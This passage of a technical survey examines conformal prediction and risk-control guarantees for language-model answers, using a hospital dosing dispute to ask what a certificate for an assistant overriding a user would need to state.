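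The small calibration sets also test the correction that conformal risk control makes for the unseen case. With 10 or 15 cases, the correction alone exceeds the 5% target, so the rule has to abstain on every question, as it did in the experiment. A rule without the correction, using the expected match count on Temporal Sequences, erred on 7.9% of questions with 10 cases and 6.8% with 15. With 3,200 cases, the two rules had almost identical error rates, at 3.5% and 3.6%.

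The same tables include bounds that should hold with 95% probability over calibration sets, and some of those results can't be right. No valid bound of this kind can certify an error rate of 10% from fewer than 29 cases, even with no errors among them. Yet with 10 cases and a 10% target, one method answered more than 99% of the Temporal Sequences questions and erred on 12.3%. The theory is sound, so the fault is presumably in the code or the reporting. A matched experiment is good for exposing such faults because the theorem specifies in advance what a correct implementation should do.

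A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions than Gemini Pro did, so it could meet the same targets while withholding fewer answers. The bigger change since 2024 is that newer methods aim to control the error rate among the answers the model gives.

### Bounding correctness among the answers given

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim to bound the probability that an answer is right, given that the system answers. Their procedure starts from the share of questions the system should answer.

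1. Compute an uncertainty score for the model's answer to each of the n calibration questions.
2. Choose a share 1 − α of questions to answer, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. Answer a new question if its score is at or below the threshold.

Here α is the share of questions withheld and sets no limit on errors. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the expected answer rate is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). For correctness, Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

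P(right, given answered) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered).

They bound the first factor by applying conformal prediction to only the calibration answers that were right, and they bound the denominator with the upper limit on the answer rate. For P(right), the model's true accuracy, they use c/n, the share of calibration answers that were right. They say that exchangeability makes the two equal, but it doesn't. P(right) is a fixed number when cases are independent draws from one source, while c/n varies from one calibration set to the next.

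A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 300 of 500 calibration answers are right, the developer chooses to answer half of all questions, and 225 of the 251 answers at or below the threshold are right. The observed accuracy among answers is 225/251, or 89.6%. The formula gives

(225/301) × (300/500) / (0.5 + 1/501) = 89.3%.

The supposed lower bound is only 0.3 percentage points below the observed accuracy, but with 251 answers the observed accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about two points. If the answers are drawn independently, the true accuracy would fall below this bound for nearly half of all calibration sets. An exact binomial bound with 90% confidence would be about 87%. The formula gives a reasonable estimate, but a hospital could not use it to guarantee accuracy at its own threshold.

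The more useful contribution is the score. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, and Xu and colleagues treat these blocks as the main store of factual knowledge. They measure how much the blocks contribute to the model's internal representation, how far they rotate it, and how closely the result lines up with the directions typical of right answers. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines these measurements with the model's word probabilities.

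Xu and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets, which included general knowledge, school science and mathematical word problems. They repeated the split between calibration and test questions 1,000 times and varied the answer rate from 10% to 90%.

They report an average conditional correctness of 75.0%, the highest of the methods they compared, which means a quarter of the answers were wrong on average. They don't give a single answer rate for this figure, so it is hard to compare with the 2024 results.

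With Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the new score ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 71% to 86% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 53% to 71% for a standard score based on average word probability. To check whether the extra training explained the gain, Xu and colleagues gave most of the competing scores the same kind of trained classifier, which often made those scores perform worse.

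The new score requires access to the model's internals, so it loses an advantage of conformal methods, which can usually be applied without that access. It also requires many labels. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to build the score and only 10% to calibrate the threshold.

Xu and colleagues' grading may also make their results look better than they are. An automatic checker compared each answer with the reference, then two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, reviewed only the answers it had marked wrong. This review could change grades only from wrong to right, and unlike the 2024 study, they don't bound the grader's mistakes.

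Dong and Shinnou, whose confidence bounds do allow for sampling error, report that their method controlled the error rate among answers from seven language models. Confirming this kind of guarantee requires counting how many calibration sets produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target, because the average error can be below the target even when the failure probability is well above δ. This check is particularly important for their method because their published algorithm omits the correction for trying many thresholds.

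### Removing or weakening claims

A long answer may be mostly right, and abstaining would discard the correct parts too. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead remove the least certain claims from GPT-4's answers and keep the rest.

1. Use the model to split its answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, for instance by asking the model how sure it is or by checking how often the claim recurs in other sampled answers.
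3. For each calibration answer, mark the claims as true or false and record the highest score of any false claim.
4. Set the threshold from these recorded scores as in split conformal prediction. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above it, and merge them into a text.

If the cases are exchangeable, the remaining claims are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is the rank argument for split conformal prediction. A false claim remains only if the highest-scoring false claim in the new answer scores above the threshold, which happens with probability at most α.

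The theory also covers making claims vaguer. Mohri and Hashimoto associate each answer with the set of all statements that imply it. More statements imply "the dose is between 125 and 500 mg" than imply "the dose is 250 mg", so giving the range instead of the exact dose enlarges the set, just as lowering α enlarges an ordinary prediction set. Every statement implies an answer with no claims, so such an answer always counts as correct.

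The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on biographies in the FActScore benchmark, from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions (questions people typed into a search engine), and from 75% to 95% on the mathematics problems in MATH. The edited answers kept most of the original claims.

The starting levels come from a model that is now several generations old. The trade-off between correctness and claims retained does not depend on the model in the same way, because a developer can always raise correctness by deleting more claims. Reports should therefore give the share of claims retained alongside a correctness rate, much as they should give an answer rate alongside a joint error rate.

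Deletion can also remove the claim the user asked about. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that amoxicillin suits the infection (confidence 0.95), that the child should take it three times a day (0.90), and that each dose is 250 mg (0.81). With a threshold of 0.85, the method keeps the first two claims and deletes the dose. The remaining claims may well be correct, but they don't resolve the dispute. Xu and colleagues make the related criticism that guarantees based on implication can let through incomplete or misleading answers. The guarantee also covers only questions exchangeable with the calibration questions, and questions padded with distracting material may not be exchangeable with them.

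### Sampling until a set contains an acceptable answer

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) builds a prediction set for open questions by sampling answers one at a time. The procedure discards an answer if its quality score is too low or it closely resembles one already in the set. Sampling stops when confidence in the set is high enough or the number of samples reaches a fixed limit.

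Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test to choose a threshold for each of these three decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the resulting answer sets contain an acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − α of new questions.

Sampling answers from the model restores the candidate list that ordinary conformal prediction requires, but the list can contain only what the model generates. Xu and colleagues point out that this limits the coverage sampling methods can reach. If a right answer appears among the samples for only 85% of calibration questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. Drawing more samples can raise the limit, but it takes more computation and doesn't help when the model never produces the right answer.

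The set also leaves somebody to choose from it, so it can't settle a dispute in which both doses remain.

### Models that debate and refer uncertain cases to a person

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the size of the prediction set to decide when a system should act, a method they call Conformal Social Choice. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer a multiple-choice question and give a probability for every option. Over three further rounds, each model receives a summary of the others' reasoning and may revise its probabilities. The system averages the models' probabilities and applies split conformal prediction to the averages. If the prediction set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If the set contains several, the system refers the question to a person along with those options. If the set is empty, it refers the question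 alone.

The main tests used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of professional and academic questions with ten options each. Wang and colleagues split each of eight subjects in half at random, which left 4,158 test questions in total. They also tested two datasets with fewer options per question, one on logical reasoning and one on graduate-level science. With a 95% target, coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across datasets and rounds.

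Over 20 repeated splits of MMLU-Pro, average coverage stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its target, with a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points. This is about what the theory predicts, so the implementation appears to be correct. For psychology, for example, with 399 questions in each half and a 90% target, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

The practical aim is to catch errors that are hidden when debate leads the models to agree. A system that acts whenever its models agree would act on every one of these errors. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they later agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Including questions where they were unanimous from the start, the final round ended in a *wrong consensus* on 586 questions, or 14.1% of all test questions.

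With a 95% coverage target, the final prediction set contained more than one answer in 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer, so the system would have referred those cases to a person. It would also have referred 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the models agreed on the right answer. About 4% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong, compared with about 15% of all unanimous answers.

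But a much simpler rule does about as well, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Acting only when the average probability of the top answer is at least 0.95 stops 79.4% of wrong consensuses and refers 26.8% of right ones. Compared with the conformal version, this rule lets through about 15 more errors and avoids about 175 unnecessary referrals. Many hospitals would prefer that trade. The conformal version adds guaranteed coverage for the sets and a short list of options for the person who takes over.

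Results varied widely by subject. The first two columns below describe a system that stops debating as soon as the set contains only one answer. The first column gives the share of questions on which the system reached a single-answer set by the end, and the second gives its accuracy on the questions where it reached one before the final round. The last two columns describe the sets in the final round.

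| Subject | Questions reaching a single-answer set | Accuracy on early single-answer sets | Wrong consensuses referred | Right consensuses referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 94.6% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 95.7% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 95.5% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 6.2% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

Across all eight subjects, accuracy on the early single-answer sets was between 90.0% and 96.8%, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% when the system stopped as soon as the models agreed. Wang and colleagues call the gain a selection effect, because the system answers fewer questions and the debate does not improve the models' reasoning. The largest gain, 22.1 percentage points in law, is based on about 30 of 551 questions. No theorem guarantees these accuracies, because the coverage guarantee applies to all questions in a round fixed in advance, while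 the system stops at whichever round first produces a single answer.

In mathematics, the system referred only four of the 35 wrong consensuses. The models' top answer was right almost 95% of the time, so single-answer sets could nearly meet the coverage target, and few sets needed a second option. A marginal guarantee allows a strong model to make all its permitted errors in the cases where it looks most certain. In law, by contrast, the system referred right and wrong consensuses at almost the same rate.

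This experiment is closer to a dispute than the others because the models debated both the calibration questions and the test questions. Any tendency of the models to give in to each other therefore affected both sets equally. The hospital's calibration cases have not been through a debate.

Wang and colleagues note that exchangeability could fail if, for example, calibration used one year's exam and testing used another's. They say they mitigate this by splitting the data randomly, but that only keeps the problem out of the experiment. Their thresholds suggest the problem could be large. In the final round, the mathematics threshold keeps options with an average probability of at least 26%, while the law threshold keeps any above 0.3%. About a tenth of the right answers to the law calibration questions had an average probability below 1.6%. A system that used the mathematics threshold on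 law questions would therefore miss the right answer at least 10% of the time, twice the permitted rate, and probably much more often.

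## What a certificate for overriding users would have to state

The nurse has objected to 250 mg, and the hospital has to decide whether its assistant may keep to that dose. A certificate that allowed this would limit errors in one kind of case, the disputes in which the assistant overrides the user. In the form that Learn then Test provides, it would state that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

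P(the assistant is wrong, given that the user disputes its answer and the assistant overrides) ≤ α.

We call this the *override certificate*. With α = 5%, at most one override in 20 would be wrong in the long run. The matched experiments above don't estimate the probability that an override is wrong, because no user objected to an answer in any of them.

### Terms to settle before calibration

The hospital needs a written rule for what counts as a dispute. "Are you sure?" and "No, it's 500 mg" both express doubt, but the second may come more often from people who know the dose. The hospital has to use the same rule to select the calibration cases and the new ones. The certificate also has to state which users and questions it covers, and whether it counts only the first objection or every repetition.

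The certificate also has to define "wrong". Suppose the nurse's question gave the child's weight as 10 kg, and she later says it is 20 kg. An answer of 250 mg may have been right for her original question but wrong for this child. The label should therefore reflect whether the assistant's position was right given everything in the conversation up to the override. It also has to allow for disputes in which both sides are wrong, for example when the right dose is 375 mg.

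Someone other than the model and the user has to supply the right answer. If the hospital took the nurse's final word as the label, it would count an override as wrong whenever she stayed unconvinced. A language model's verdict costs less than a pharmacist's, but using it changes what the certificate means. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether each claim in a medical answer agreed with a reference answer. In one of the paper's source datasets, physicians wrote the reference answers to 201 questions and a language model wrote the rest. A threshold calibrated on such labels limits disagreement with the reference answers, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

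Which disputes are labelled matters as much as who labels them. Pharmacists mostly see disputes that somebody thought worth escalating, and these may not be exchangeable with the rest. Labelling a random sample of all disputes would avoid this problem, but a pharmacist would have to review many trivial ones.

Finally, the certificate has to distinguish between stating a view and acting on it, because the same α could be tolerable for one and reckless for the other. If the assistant only repeats that the dose is 250 mg, the nurse can still give 500 mg, so a wrong override does harm mainly when she gives in. If the assistant controls the prescription form, its error reaches the child unless someone else catches it.

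### Why a guarantee over all answers is not enough

Suppose the hospital has controlled the error rate among its assistant's confident answers so that 95% of them are right. Users dispute 8% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. These rates are made up, but studies discussed later give rates measured in real conversations. Out of 1,000 confident answers, 950 are right, and users dispute 76 of them. The other 50 are wrong, and users dispute 20 of those. So 20 of the 96 disputed answers, or 20.8%, are wrong.

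If the assistant overrode the user in all 96 disputes, it would be wrong four times as often as the nurse might expect from the 5% figure. The original guarantee still holds for the 1,000 answers as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the 96 that users chose to dispute.

In general, let ε be the error rate among confident answers, u the share of wrong answers that users dispute, and v the share of right answers that they dispute. Bayes' rule gives

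P(wrong, given disputed) = εu / (εu + (1 − ε)v).

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one. A dispute multiplies the odds of an error by u/v. In the example, the odds rise from 1/19 to 5/19, because users are five times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one.

Selection by users therefore does no harm exactly when u ≤ v, meaning that users dispute wrong answers no more often than right ones. A hospital would not want this condition to hold, because then the nurses' objections would not help identify errors. The better the nurses are at spotting mistakes, the more often the assistant is wrong in disputed cases, and if they never objected to a right answer, it would be wrong every time it overrode them.

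A certificate with a looser target than ε can still hold when users dispute wrong answers somewhat more often than correct ones. If 5% of confident answers are wrong and the target error rate among disputed answers is 10%, the target is met as long as u/v is at most 19/9, or about 2.1. If u/v is 5, the assistant would need an error rate of about 1% among its confident answers to reach 5% among the disputed ones.

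A stricter threshold might achieve that, but u/v can change along with the threshold. Users who object to an answer the model is very confident in may be more likely than other users who object to have a good reason, such as having the patient's chart in front of them. To find out, the hospital needs a calibration set that records which answers users disputed, in addition to the questions and right answers.

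### Wrongly yielding

A bound on wrong overrides does not limit how often an assistant gives in. An assistant that always yielded in the 96 disputes above would make no wrong overrides, but it would abandon 76 right answers. It would end up with a wrong dose in 79.2% of the disputes, or more if any of the users who rightly objected to the other 20 answers proposed another wrong dose.

If both errors are equally harmful, overriding every time is clearly better than yielding every time. If the user is right whenever the assistant is wrong, yielding every time does less total harm only when a wrong override is more than 76/20 = 3.8 times as harmful as a wrong yield. A hospital might well put the ratio above 3.8 for an assistant that fills in prescriptions and below 3.8 for one that only gives advice.

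The certificate therefore needs a second error rate, the probability that the user is wrong when the assistant yields. Conformal risk control can't directly bound the combined loss from wrong overrides and wrong yields, because that loss isn't monotone in the override threshold. Raising the threshold can prevent a wrong override, but it can also turn a right override into a wrong yield. A developer could instead use Learn then Test to check each candidate rule against limits on both error rates, and have the assistant abstain when the rule neither overrides nor yields.

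An assistant that sends every dispute to the pharmacist would still meet both limits. So the hospital should also ask for a lower bound on the share of disputes that the assistant resolves, similar to the one Yu and Liu give for the answer rate. The abstention floor limits how high this share can be. With 5% targets for both errors, the assistant could override in at most 83.3% of these 96 disputes and yield in at most 21.9%.

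### No useful guarantee for every single question

The nurse might reasonably want a guarantee for her own question instead of an average over disputes. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why she can't have a useful one without further assumptions. They imagine a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Marginal coverage of 95% allows the predictions to be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Conditional coverage would require 95% for each patient, given that patient's exact characteristics.

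A theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman concerns prediction intervals for numerical outcomes. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length for almost every case whose exact characteristics have zero probability of recurring.

An informal version of the argument goes as follows.

1. Take any new question x that has no exact match in the calibration set, and a very small group of questions around it.
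2. Change the right answers within that group to anything at all. If the group is small enough, the calibration set almost certainly contains none of it, so the data look the same as before.
3. The method therefore produces the same prediction set for x as before.
4. The guarantee has to hold for the changed distribution too. So whatever the new right answer is, the set must contain it with probability at least 1 − α.

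With four candidate doses and α = 10%, each dose would have to be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set would contain at least 3.6 doses on average. The same argument restricts overrides even more. If the assistant's answer in step 2 is wrong throughout the small group, every override there is an error. A rule that limits the error rate among overrides for every question and every distribution can therefore practically never override.

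Estimating the chance of an error on one particular question has the same problem. That chance is a conditional mean, the average of a 0-or-1 loss given the question, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several papers that prove similar impossibility results for conditional means. The hospital can still estimate the chance for a question that many people ask in exactly the same form, because it can collect enough labelled copies of that question.

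Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share ρ of all cases. Ordinary conformal prediction meets it when run at the stricter error level αρ, because the method then misses the right answer in at most a share αρ of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one group of share ρ, that group's error rate is at most α. With α = 5% and ρ = 10%, this approach requires marginal coverage of 99.5%.

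Their main theorem shows that no method can do much better when the cases have continuous characteristics. On average, any such method's intervals must be at least 1 − α times the shortest length with which someone who knew the distribution could get marginal coverage of 1 − αρ.

A marginal guarantee implies little about the error rate among disputed answers. In the example, users dispute 9.6% of confident answers. If all we know is that 5% of confident answers are wrong, every one of those errors could be among the disputed answers, giving an error rate there of 5/9.6, or 52%. To bring this worst case down to 5%, the hospital would need an error rate of 0.48% among all confident answers.

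Protecting every conceivable group sacrifices a lot, and the hospital is worried about only one group, which it can name in advance. Barber and colleagues show that much better results are possible for a limited collection of groups. The results depend on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that it can divide into "in the group" and "out of the group" in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the size of the calibration set, a version of split conformal prediction gives intervals nearly as short as the best intervals of the same form. If it is at least 2n + 2 for almost every choice of cases, where n is the number of labelled cases, the hospital is left with the trivial solution.

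That result rules out some promises that sound natural. Suppose the hospital wants the guarantee to hold for every cluster of similar questions, where each question is represented by a list of 4,096 numbers and similarity is measured by the distance between lists. These clusters have a VC dimension of 4,097. If we treat the lists as continuous, the hospital would need more than 2,047 labelled cases before any method could improve on the trivial solution.

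### Calibrating on disputes

The simplest way to get a guarantee for disputes is to calibrate on disputes. If past and new disputes are exchangeable, every theorem for exchangeable cases applies to them. To get the override certificate, the hospital would run Learn then Test on labelled disputes, which also requires the disputes to be independent draws from one source.

Such a certificate is hard to obtain because there are few disputes to label. In the example, 1,000 confident answers produce only 96 disputes, 20 of them over wrong answers. Certifying a 5% error rate with δ = 10% at a fixed threshold requires 45 overrides with no errors or 77 with one. The assistant was right in only 76 of the disputes, so the score would have to rank them almost perfectly to reach 77 overrides with one error. Certifying with 45 overrides would require that none of the 20 wrong answers be among the 45 highest-scoring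 disputes. A hospital with a more ordinary score would need several times as many disputes.

Calibrating each group separately is wasteful when there are many groups, and awkward when they overlap, as "disputes" and "questions about children" do. Cherian and colleagues' method handles overlapping groups together and lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt and the response. Like Mohri and Hashimoto's method, it filters claims out of long answers.

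1. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold at which the filter removes every false claim.
2. Fit a function that predicts a high quantile of these thresholds from the features (the 90th percentile if α = 10%). The fit includes the new case, with a trial value in place of its unknown threshold.
3. Use the largest trial value that is no higher than the fitted function's prediction for the new case. A small random adjustment makes the guarantee exact.

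The developer chooses a class of functions f in advance, and the guarantee for exchangeable cases is

E[f(X) × (I − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in the class,

where X stands for the features and I is 1 if the filtered answer contains no false claims and 0 otherwise. If the class contains only constants, this is the usual marginal guarantee. If it contains a function that is 1 for disputes and 0 for everything else, the probability of an answer free of false claims is exactly 1 − α among disputes.

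Cherian and colleagues tested the method on short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, with a limit of three false claims per biography. They grouped the people by page views. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. Their method held the error rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

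They also let the promised probability vary from question to question. In one example, a question about shingles vaccination, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. A nurse may find an answer marked 63% more useful than no answer, provided that answers marked 63% are right 63% of the time.

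One obstacle to using the method for overrides is that it counts deletions as successes, just as the joint error rate counts abstentions as successes. Applied to disputes, the method would therefore limit the share of disputes that end in a wrong override, but not the share of overrides that are wrong.

The other obstacle is that the hospital's calibration cases must include a record of whether a user disputed the answer, and the class must include a function of that record. Cherian and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds under certain covariate shifts, those that make questions more or less frequent in proportion to some function f in the class. Such a shift could account for users disputing some topics more than others, but it leaves the relation between question and right answer unchanged. In the example, users object more often when the answer is wrong, so two questions with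 the same features have different error rates depending on whether anyone objected, and reweighting by topic can't correct for this.

### Guarantees after selection

In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) study the general problem of guarantees for cases selected after looking at the data. They cite a drug-discovery dataset on which a conformal method had a nominal error level of 1%. Some compounds looked promising because their prediction sets contained only "active", and more than 30% of those sets were wrong.

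The remedy is to calibrate only on cases that would have been selected in the same way. The method swaps each calibration case with the new case and checks whether the selection rule would then have picked the calibration case. Those that pass form a *reference set*. They are exchangeable with the new case given that it was selected, so a threshold computed from their scores gives coverage of at least 1 − α among selected cases. This works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, including rules that compare new cases with each other, such as "the ten most confident answers today".

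A hospital can apply its own rules to old cases, but it can't work out from those cases alone which answers a nurse would have disputed. It would have to show her the calibration answers and record which ones she disputed, or use conversations in which nurses had already reacted to the model's answers. With such records, it can treat "disputed, and confident enough to override" like any other selection rule.

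Even then, Jin and Ren guarantee coverage for a set of answers, while an override needs a single answer. If the assistant overrides only when the recalculated set contains only its own answer, it is selecting again, and the guarantee doesn't cover this further selection, as with the single-answer sets discussed earlier. Learn then Test avoids this problem because it directly tests the error rate among the final overrides.

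### The conversation as the unit

The disputes considered so far consist of one objection and one reply, but real disputes can be longer, and the assistant may have to decide several times in one conversation whether to override the user. Successive turns are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. An objection can't precede the answer it objects to, and a third objection usually follows two failed attempts to persuade the assistant. The sampling method for open questions described earlier assumes that prompts are independent draws, so it excludes multi-turn dialogue.

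Whole conversations can still be exchangeable. If the hospital draws 501 whole conversations at random from its records, every ordering of those conversations is equally likely, no matter how strongly the turns within each one depend on each other. Calibration then has to use one loss per conversation.

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) do this for a different task in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*. Their system follows a dialogue between two people and predicts whether a speaker's emotional state is about to change. At each decision point it either submits a prediction or waits. The loss for a dialogue is the share of submitted predictions that are wrong, or 0 if the system submits none.

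This loss isn't monotone, so they replace its value at each threshold with the largest value it takes at that threshold or any higher one. This works because the loss is a share between 0 and 1 and the target is α instead of zero, although the same replacement failed for the error rate among answers. Conformal risk control then bounds the expected loss on a new dialogue.

The table gives their results for a target of 10%, averaged over 20 random splits. DailyDialog and MELD are collections of dialogues, and the answer rate is the share of possible predictions that the system submitted.

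| Dialogues and model | Average loss | Average loss in dialogues with at least one prediction | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, recurrent network | 8.6% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| DailyDialog, psychology-based model | 7.4% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| MELD, recurrent network | 7.7% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| MELD, psychology-based model | 6.0% | 15.0% | 4.9% |

The average loss met the target in all four cases, and in all eight combinations with looser targets. But a dialogue counts as perfect if the model submits no predictions. In a typical MELD dialogue where the recurrent network submitted any predictions, more than half of them were wrong. The MELD figures are rough because only 68 dialogues were available for calibration and testing combined. Wen and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't bound the error rate among submitted predictions.

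Averaging over conversations also hides what happens at individual turns. Suppose an assistant overrides the user once in each of 90 conversations, always rightly, and ten times in each of ten longer conversations, where it is wrong half the time. If a conversation's loss is the share of its overrides that are wrong, the average loss is 5%, yet 50 of the 190 overrides, or 26%, are wrong. All 50 errors could come late in the long conversations, after the user has objected many times. A nurse about to object for the sixth time therefore cannot use the 5% average to judge how likely the next reply is to be wrong.

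A stricter loss would be 1 if a conversation contains any wrong override and 0 otherwise. A 5% limit on its average would mean that, at any particular turn, at most 5% of conversations contain a wrong override. This is still a joint error rate, so it doesn't limit the fraction of overrides at that turn that are wrong.

Two other methods treat a sequence of dependent steps as one case. In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divide one error budget among the rounds in which a model searches for documents and reasons about them, and they allow "Can't Answer" at the end. No user objects between rounds.

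*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions for robots into logical formulas through a chain of questions, and its guarantee covers the whole translation. When two language models can't settle a step, a user chooses among the remaining options or stops the translation if none is correct. The method relies on the user to recognise the right answer, but a dispute puts that ability in doubt.

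The emotion forecaster only listens, so the developer can replay a recorded dialogue with a different threshold and compute what the loss would have been. This doesn't work for the hospital's assistant, because an assistant that overrides users takes part in the conversation. If a stricter threshold had made it yield at the second turn, the nurse would not have sent the third message in the record. The hospital can therefore calculate the loss only up to the first turn at which the new rule would have behaved differently. To measure the loss after that turn, it needs new conversations held under the new rule. Users who get used to that rule may also start to object to different answers, which is a feedback-induced shift.

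## What is proved when exchangeability fails

A hospital may have thousands of labelled ordinary questions and very few labelled disputes. If it calibrates on the ordinary questions and applies the resulting threshold to disputes, the cases aren't exchangeable and the theorems above guarantee nothing. Other theorems make weaker assumptions, for example that the disputes differ only a little from the ordinary questions, or that the hospital knows how they differ. These theorems are useful for disputes only if the hospital can check whether their assumptions hold.

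### How much coverage a shift can cost

The *total variation distance* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the calibration cases come from P and the new case from Q. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in a lemma in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that split conformal prediction then has coverage of at least 1 − α minus the distance between P and Q.

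1. Fix a calibration set, and with it the threshold. Whether the prediction set contains the right answer now depends only on the new case.
2. The probability that it does is lower under Q than under P by at most the total variation distance.
3. This holds for every calibration set, so it also holds on average, and average coverage under P is at least 1 − α.

By the same argument, the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1 rises by at most the distance.

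In the invented example from the previous section, 5% of all confident answers are wrong, but 20.8% of disputed ones are. This difference in error rates makes the distance between the two distributions at least 0.158, and it is larger if disputed answers also differ in other ways, such as topic. With a 90% target, the lemma then guarantees coverage of 74.2% at best. Subtracting 0.158 is not excessive here, because the error rate does rise by that much, from 5% to 20.8%.

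The effect on overrides can be worse. Suppose the hospital set a joint error rate of 5% on ordinary questions, and the distance is 0.158. The lemma then limits wrong overrides to 20.8% of disputes. If the assistant overrides in half of all disputes, up to 41.6% of its overrides could be wrong.

To use the lemma, the hospital needs an upper limit on the distance, and the example gives only a lower one. Coverage depends only on how often the right answer's score falls at or below the threshold, so the hospital could just compare the scores of right answers in ordinary questions and in disputes. But it can't compute those scores for disputes until somebody has labelled the disputes. With 96 labelled disputes, a standard confidence bound on the distribution of scores still leaves a margin of about 11 percentage points at 90% confidence. And a hospital with labelled disputes can calibrate on them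 directly, without the lemma.

### Giving more weight to similar cases

Some calibration cases may resemble the new case more than others. If questions change gradually over a year, last week's are a better guide than last winter's. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed without looking at the data. The new case has weight 1, which counts toward the total weight. The threshold is the lowest score q such that the calibration cases scoring at or below q hold at least a share 1 − α of that total.

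Let w̃ᵢ be the weight of case i divided by the total weight. Write Z for the whole sequence of n + 1 cases, and Zⁱ for the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × (total variation distance between Z and Zⁱ).

The theorem makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the cases, and the proof replaces the usual shuffle with a single swap.

1. Call a case strange if its score is so high that the cases scoring at or above it hold no more than a share α of the total weight. The strange cases together never hold more than α.
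2. Pick one of the n + 1 positions at random, with probabilities equal to the normalised weights, and swap the case there with the new case. If the prediction set misses the right answer, the case now in the chosen position is strange. *(This line needs the new case's weight to be at least as large as any other.)*
3. Swapping changes the probability that position i holds a strange case by at most the distance between Z and Zⁱ.
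4. Without these changes, the probability that the chosen position holds a strange case would be at most α, by line 1. Adding the weighted changes gives the bound.

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out, weighting then does not harm coverage, though it makes the threshold depend on fewer cases.

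For independent cases, the distance between Z and Zⁱ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the distance between a past case's distribution and the new case's grows by 0.0001 with each step into the past. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound on lost coverage is 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 0.99 times the weight of the case after it, the bound falls to 2 points, but the threshold then depends mostly on the latest few hundred cases. In a test on Australian electricity data with a 90% target, this kind of weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

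Sudden changes are harder to handle. If the hospital replaces the model, the older scores may be useless. With the same weights, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ once the hospital has labelled k cases from the new model. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and falls below 5 after about 300.

The bound can be small even when the data are clearly not exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a yes-or-no outcome alternates, say between 49% and 51%. In a long enough sequence, a statistician could be nearly certain that the order matters, yet coverage falls by at most four percentage points. A test that rejects exchangeability therefore doesn't show that a threshold has failed. But a small loss matters more when the target is strict. If the target error rate is 0.1%, losing one percentage point of coverage raises it to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

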